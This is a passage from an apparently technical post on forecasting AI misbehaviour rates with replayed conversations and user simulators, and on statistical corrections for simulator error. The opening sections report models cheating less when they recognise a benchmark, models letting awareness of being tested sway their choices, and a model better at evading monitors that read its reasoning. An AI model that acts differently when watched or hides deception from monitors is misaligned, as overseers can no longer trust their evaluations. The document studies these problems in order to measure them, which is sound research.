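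A small experiment with two of Anthropic's models shows that the response to a test can change quickly from one model to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor peralice put each model in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Telling the model at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced cheating from 57% to 53% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2.

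Suppose a developer had used only the version with the extra line and wanted to predict behaviour without it. The correction learned from Fable 5.1 would be 57 / 53, or 1.08. Applying it to Fable 5.2 would give 7.5%, but the actual rate was 34%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial environment. Fable 5.2 may also have recognised some of the prompts without the line as tests, in which case its rate in real use could be above 34%.

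Developers do not always publish what they would need to estimate this effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence an important choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the influence made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

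The same trend appears at OpenAI. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the list of its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes that people should assume future Astra models will always detect when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. This is a prediction, and the increase alone does not show that Astra recognises replayed conversations.

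In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This matters for replay because the deception graders use the model's reasoning. If a new model hides deception equally well in simulated and real conversations, both measured rates will be too low but will still match, so the forecast will look accurate after release.

OpenAI had already added a caution to the GPT-6 Astra system card in September. The company said that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

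### Why replay carried over between GPT-5 releases

Despite these problems, replay forecasts stayed informative across three successive GPT-5 releases. Replay's design avoids some of the problems. It uses real user messages, which labels from the old agent's conversations can't distort. The candidate also writes only one response, so it can't change what the user says next.

Simulating only one response could also make the forecasts worse, but in preliminary experiments Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Users' reactions may have changed little between these releases, at least in ways that affected the misbehaviour rates. That would also fit the relatively small prefix errors for GPT-5.4.

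The team suspects that its simulation also has a fixed bias, which matters most for behaviours whose real rates barely change. A correction from an earlier model could remove such a bias. The correction carried over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 reduced the typical error, but only slightly.

All of these releases belonged to one family of chat models, and people used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that the results are not evidence that replay would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Old conversations contain few requests for a tool that did not exist yet. New apps, privacy settings and world events can also change what people ask, even if the model stays the same.

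The footwear study suggests that more varied logs would help. Its best simulator was trained on nine assistants with deliberately different styles, which gave it examples of how users adapt to different agents, and it then worked with four unfamiliar assistants. A developer with logs from three or four similar releases has much less evidence of how users adapt.

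## When should a discrepancy term be used, and what else can be done?

Whether to use a discrepancy term depends on what the developer wants from the fit. To learn a hidden parameter, such as users' patience, the developer needs the term whenever the simulator's plausible error resembles the parameter's effect and is larger than the sampling error. The term helps only if the developer knows something about the error that the logs don't contain. To predict behaviour under conditions that the logs cover, any flexible correction is enough, even if the parameter estimate is wrong. For conditions outside the logs, such as a new model, no correction is reliable without further assumptions or new data.

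### Learning a hidden parameter

A developer can compare the sampling error with the error from model discrepancy before fitting anything. In the patience simulator, the bias in θ is the average discrepancy. Suppose the developer thinks this average has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the logs contain 100 users who received a wrong answer and 30 of them left, the sampling error is 4.6 points, and allowing for the discrepancy raises the total only slightly, to 5.0. With 50,000 such users, the sampling error is 0.2 points and the total is 2.0, so leaving δ out would make the estimate look ten times as precise as it is.

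Adding δ makes the uncertainty estimates more realistic, but it does not by itself recover the true θ. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (Woody, Ghaffari and Hund, 2019) notes that every calibration method needs assumptions about the form of the discrepancy to estimate parameters accurately. The logs can't supply those assumptions, so the developer has to get them from people or from other experiments.

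### Asking experts about the error

Statisticians call the process of turning expert knowledge into a prior for δ elicitation. The manual for mogp-emulator, a software package for emulators, describes the steps in its *Discussion* of expert assessment. Experts list the simulator's known defects, separating them into causes that are as independent as possible. For each defect, they judge how much fixing it would change the output. The analyst converts these judgements into means and standard deviations and combines them.

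Here is an invented example for the patience simulator, in percentage points:

| Known defect | Effect of fixing it at turn 1 | Effect at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is called away from their desk | +5 (standard deviation 3) | +5 (3) |
| All users are equally patient | 0 (0) | −5 (4) |
| The simulated answers are too short | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Total | +5 (3.2) | 0 (5.1) |

The means add, and so do the variances. If 30% of real users leave at turn one, the estimate of θ from that turn is 25%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 31%. If ten of every 30 departing users were called away, the true value is 20%, which the interval just includes. Interruptions can only add departures, so the common assumption that δ has a mean of zero would be a poor choice here. It would give an interval from 24% to 36%, which excludes 20%.

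When a simulator has many outputs, the experts also have to judge how the errors are correlated. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of formal assessment gives an example from cosmology, with 11 outputs that count young and old galaxies of different brightness. A cosmologist described all the discrepancies with three numbers: one variance, one correlation between galaxies of similar age, and one between young and old galaxies. A developer could treat OpenAI's 20 misbehaviour categories the same way, replacing 190 separate correlations with three: one within deception, one within disallowed content, and one between the two groups.

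### Changing the simulator to see what matters

Experiments on the simulator can replace some of this guesswork. In *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025) use "internal discrepancy" for the part of the error that such experiments can measure, and "external discrepancy" for the rest, which still needs expert judgement.

To measure the internal part, the analyst picks a value of θ and repeatedly changes things that the simulator normally holds fixed. The spread of the results shows how much those simplifications could matter. Goldstein and colleagues did this with a simple predator-prey model, using 200 combinations of changes to the starting populations and drift in the birth and death rates. The starting populations caused most of the uncertainty early on, while the drifting rates sometimes caused most of it later. The total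 uncertainty was well below the 15% error that they had cautiously assumed at the start. It also differed between parameter values, so a single figure would have been misleading.

The developer could vary a simulated user's language model, the wording of its instructions and the delay before each reply. But simulators can share an error, as Zerhoudi found with opinion surveys, and swapping one for another does not reveal it.

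### Predicting within the logged conditions

A developer who only wants predictions can estimate the error directly and ignore θ. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to do this for language models that stand in for people in experiments. In plug-in bias correction, the researcher estimates the average error under each condition from cases with both a real and a simulated outcome, then subtracts it from the other simulated outcomes. If the rate at which simulated users leave is 6 percentage points too high during coding tasks and 2 points too low during writing tasks, the developer subtracts 6 points from the coding rate and adds 2 to the writing rate.

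The correction has to include any condition the developer wants to compare. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, but a regression that used them was biased by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Small errors can have this effect when related to the variable under study.

Conversations raise a further difficulty, because an error at one turn affects later turns. Wilkinson, Vrettas and colleagues, in *Quantifying simulator discrepancy in discrete-time dynamical simulators*, learn the error one step at a time:

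next state = f(current state) + δ(current state) + noise

For a simulated user, the state might include the number of wrong answers so far and whether the user has complained. Each logged conversation then gives one example of the error per turn, whereas a correction for whole conversations would get only one per conversation. Wilkinson and colleagues fix the simulator's parameters beforehand because their aim is prediction.

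They test the corrected forecasts on separate data with the continuous ranked probability score. For a forecast distribution and an outcome y, the score is

E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

where Y and Y′ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. If 33% of users leave, a forecast of exactly 30% scores 3.0. A normal forecast centred on 30% scores 1.8 with a standard deviation of 3 points and 7.1 with a standard deviation of 30. The score therefore penalises both false precision and vagueness.

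Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LABO*, use Kennedy and O'Hagan's structure to correct a language model's predictions. Their system searches for good recipes in fields such as chemistry, where each laboratory experiment is expensive. The language model predicts how well a recipe x will work, and the system treats its predictions as the simulator:

real result = ρ × prediction + δ(x)

The predictions and δ have separate Gaussian processes. The system estimates ρ by least squares from recipes with both a prediction and an experiment, then fits δ to the remaining errors. It also calculates the share of the uncertainty that comes from δ:

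σ_δ² / (ρ²σ_L² + σ_δ²)

where σ_L is the uncertainty about the language model's prediction. If this share is above a chosen threshold, the system asks for a real experiment. For example, if σ_δ is 3 and ρσ_L is 4, δ contributes 36% of the variance. With a threshold of 50%, the system would rely on the language model. If σ_δ were 8, the share would be 80% and it would request an experiment.

Chen and colleagues report that the system found better recipes than ordinary optimisation in the same number of experiments when the language model's predictions were helpful, and did about as well when they were not. The system has no hidden θ, so it doesn't have to separate θ from δ. Its recipes are also mostly quantities, so the Gaussian process can use a natural distance between them, which misbehaviour categories lack.

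### Predicting outside the logged conditions

A simulator can still be useful for a new system if it can run that system in advance. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) tested this on two past changes to Amazon's policy for ordering stock. They trained a forecasting model on simulations of each new policy and used it to predict the total volume of arriving goods. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on real records from older policies.

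For one policy, the average error of forecasts two weeks ahead was 11.7% with simulated data and 14.8% with the old records. For the other, it was 15.3% with simulated data and 27.8% with the old records. Although real orders for individual products were typically only about 0.7 times the simulated ones, the simulator showed how the new policy would respond, which the old records could not.

After four weeks of real data, the researchers began correcting the forecasts with a straight line, which amounts to a ρ and a constant δ. At best, this reduced the error from 9.4% to 6.9%, but it did not help at every forecasting distance. A developer could do the same after a release, using the uncorrected simulation at first and a simple correction once real data arrive. Simulation was easier for Amazon, however, because its simulator could replay past customer demand on the assumption that ordering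 decisions don't affect demand, whereas a chatbot's users react to what it writes.

### When to leave the term out

A plain replay has no tuned setting to bias, so it needs no separate discrepancy term δ in the fitting. The term is also unnecessary when sampling error is much larger than any plausible discrepancy, or when changing θ cannot reproduce the discrepancy's shape. If a tuning parameter has no real meaning, an ordinary fit is enough as long as it predicts held-out logs well and the developer doesn't use it for new conditions.

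A good fit alone is not a reason to leave δ out. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of informal assessment warns that a zero estimate for the variance of δ means only that some parameter value matches the data well enough without a correction, not that the simulator is perfect.

Leaving δ out can also make a useful simulator look useless, according to mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of why discrepancy matters. Suppose 30% of 10,000 real users leave and the simulator predicts 27%. If the developer allows only for sampling error, the prediction is 6.5 standard deviations from the observed rate, and they would reject the simulator. Adding a δ with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points reduces the gap to 1.5 standard deviations.

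### Three checks

One check is to refit θ on different time windows, turns or task types and see whether the estimate changes. In the invented example of patient and impatient users, the estimate is 0.30 from the first turn and 0.19 from the third. These are 4.7 standard errors apart with 1,000 users, which is clear evidence of the problem, but only 1.5 apart with 100 users, which could easily be chance. The check misses any error that is the same everywhere, such as a constant rate of interruptions. A change in θ may also reflect a real change in users' patience rather than an error in the simulator.

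Another check is to create synthetic logs with a known θ and a known fault, then try to recover θ. Suppose the developer sets θ to 20% and raises the interruption rate by 10 percentage points at each of three turns. An ordinary fit estimates θ at 30%. A Kennedy-O'Hagan fit with a length scale of three turns and a zero-mean δ gives the same estimate, but its interval depends on the assumed size of δ. If δ has a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval is about 27% to 33%, which excludes the true 20%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the interval is about 14% to 46%, which includes it.

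The planted fault should differ in form from the one assumed in the fit, or the test will be too easy. In their predator-prey example, Goldstein and colleagues generated the "real" data with rates that drifted along a parabola, but assumed wave-shaped drift when they assessed the discrepancy. Still, such a test covers only the faults that someone thought to plant.

The developer can also hold out a whole release by fitting the simulator and any correction to earlier releases, recording a forecast for the next one, and comparing it with what happened. This is the most realistic test of prediction, but it is a poor check on θ, because a simulator with the wrong θ can still forecast well. Success on a few releases is also weak evidence that a correction helps, since a correction with an even chance of helping each time would help three times in a row one time in eight.

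### An error that leaves no trace in the logs

A simulator with a constant offset can pass the refitting and held-out checks with a wrong θ. Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2025) introduced this example in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*. In the version described earlier, from *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, lowering θ by the offset makes the simulated data match the real data perfectly.

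Suppose that 30% of users really give up after a wrong answer, but the simulator adds 5 points to every result. The developer's prior for θ is centred on the correct 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each observation is the percentage who leave in a batch of 21 users, which has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the observations average exactly 30%, the posterior develops as follows:

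| Batches observed | Estimate of θ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 27.5% | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 25.2% | 1.0 point |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 0.1 points |

The developer started with the right answer, and fitting to the data replaced it with a wrong one. Separate fits to coding and writing tasks would both give 25%. No test comparing simulated with real outputs could find a difference, because the outputs match. Forecasts for the next release would also be right if the offset stayed the same. By the usual statistical definition, this simulator is not misspecified, since one of its settings reproduces the data exactly.

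Adding a zero-mean δ does not help either. The true θ requires a discrepancy of −5 points at every turn, while θ = 25% requires none, so the fit favors the wrong value. Planting an offset in synthetic logs would show that the method is vulnerable to one, but not whether the real logs contain one.

### Cases with a known parameter

The developer could detect the offset using cases where θ is already known. If they knew that θ was 30% for one group of users, they could run the simulator at 30% and see that it produced 35%.

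Wehenkel and colleagues' method, RoPE, uses a small set of real cases with known θ. According to *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2025), RoPE runs the simulator at each case's θ to get a matched pair of real and simulated observations. It uses these pairs to learn how real observations differ from simulated ones, then matches new real observations to similar simulations.

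The correction can also make the fit worse. *MA-SBI* (2026), which proposes a rival method, compares RoPE with an uncorrected fit on an artificial problem. The score measures how well a classifier can distinguish each method's posterior from the correct one, from 0.5 (best) to 1 (worst). The uncorrected fit scored 0.76, and a version of RoPE close to the published one scored 0.89. With 200 test observations instead of 12, RoPE's score improved only to 0.86.

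The larger obstacle for user simulation is finding the known cases. One test in *Flow Matching Calibration* uses a wind tunnel, where the experimenters can set the position of a hatch exactly and record the air pressure. A developer can't set a real user's patience this way. They could hire people to play users with a given intention, but those people's messages may differ from the messages of users who really have it.

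### Widening the interval

Another option is to accept the best-fitting θ and report more uncertainty about it. Woody and colleagues do this with a Gibbs posterior, which replaces the likelihood with a loss function that measures how badly each θ fits:

p(θ | data) ∝ exp(−w × loss(data, θ)) × p(θ)

The weight w controls how much the data count. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, w = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. With a flat prior and a loss that is quadratic in θ, such as squared error, the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√w. For example, w would have to be 0.01 to increase the standard deviation from the 0.2 points obtained with 50,000 users to 2 points.

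Woody and colleagues choose w by generating many artificial datasets with plausible discrepancies and checking how often the resulting intervals contain the target value. This avoids fitting a Gaussian process for δ, but it still requires assumptions about δ. The loss function still determines the centre of the estimate, so in the offset example squared error would still give 25%, with a wider interval. If the developer knows in which conditions the simulator is reliable, they can do better by choosing a loss that counts only those conditions.

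Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, widen intervals by limiting how many simulated answers are used. Suppose 40% of simulated users leave but the real figure is 48%. With 10,000 simulated users, the usual 95% interval is 39% to 41%, which excludes the real figure. With only 50, it would be 26% to 54%, which includes it.

Huang and colleagues choose the number of simulated respondents using earlier survey questions that real people have answered. They take the largest number at which the intervals still contain the real averages for nearly all of those questions. For 95% intervals, they allow at most 2.5% to miss, because the real averages are also slightly uncertain. They also widen every interval by a fixed factor, which the example leaves out. The resulting number is roughly how many real respondents the language model can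 stand in for.

A developer could use task types with known leaving rates in place of the survey questions. The guarantee holds on average over similar questions, so it would not cover a new task type that differed from all the others. The method also doesn't correct the simulator's bias, and a poor simulator gets a wide interval.

### Correcting an average with paired cases

If the developer only needs an average, they can correct its bias without modelling δ or learning θ. They run a large number of simulations and pair a random sample of them with real cases. The average difference within the pairs is called the rectifier:

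corrected average = average of all simulations + average of (real − simulated) in the pairs

Suppose the simulated user leaves in 40% of 10,000 simulated conversations. The developer also has 400 separate pairs of real and simulated conversations. In 9% of these pairs only the real user leaves, and in 1% only the simulated user does. The rectifier is 9 − 1 = 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 48%.

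The variance of the difference within a pair is 0.09 + 0.01 − 0.08² = 0.0936. The simulated outcomes have a variance of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The standard error is

√(0.0936/400 + 0.24/10,000) = 0.016

If the 400 real cases alone also gave 48%, the standard error would be √(0.48 × 0.52/400), or 0.025. Adding the simulations reduces the standard error as much as increasing the real sample from 400 to about 970 would.

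This gain depends on how often the two halves of a pair agree. The next table keeps the rectifier at 8 points but changes the share of pairs that disagree:

| Pairs that disagree | Standard error with simulations | Real cases alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| 25% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.025 |

When 25% of the pairs disagree, the simulations add nothing to the estimate. If the simulated outcomes were unrelated to the real ones, about half of the pairs would disagree, and using the correction would be worse than ignoring the simulations. The estimate is still unbiased in every row. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes, for robot tests, that this holds however inaccurate the simulator is, provided the pairs are a random sample of the cases of interest.

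Hullman and colleagues describe a version that avoids the loss of precision by giving the simulations a weight, λ:

average of real cases − λ × (simulated average in the pairs − simulated average in the large set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the rectifier, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the simulations. In the example with 10% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.79 and the standard error falls slightly, to 0.015. With unrelated outcomes, the best λ is zero and the standard error returns to 0.025.

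*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied the rectifier to robots that pick up objects, using 60 paired trials and at least 700 extra simulations. The method cut the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25% when real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and by over 20% when the correlation was 0.59. In another set of trials, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit. To make the pairs agree better, the researchers ran each simulation from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaged the results. A developer could similarly simulate each real conversation several times and average the scores.

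The gains have been smaller in studies of people. In one study that Hullman and colleagues review, researchers combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predictions from a language model. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Two surveys showed gains of up to 14%. The worked example gives a much larger gain because its outcomes have a correlation of 0.81. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the bias would be just as happy using those data alone.

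The main limitation for a release forecast is that the rectifier needs real outcomes from the candidate model, which don't exist until some users have tried it. The rectifier can therefore help during a limited trial but not before one. Pairs from the previous model would correct the error for that model, which may differ from the error for the candidate.

This method also works poorly for rare misbehaviour. If real and simulated responses are flagged equally often, the rectifier improves precision only when more than half of the flagged real responses have simulated pairs that are also flagged. A misbehaviour that appears at random in one response out of 10,000 will rarely appear again when the model answers the same message again.
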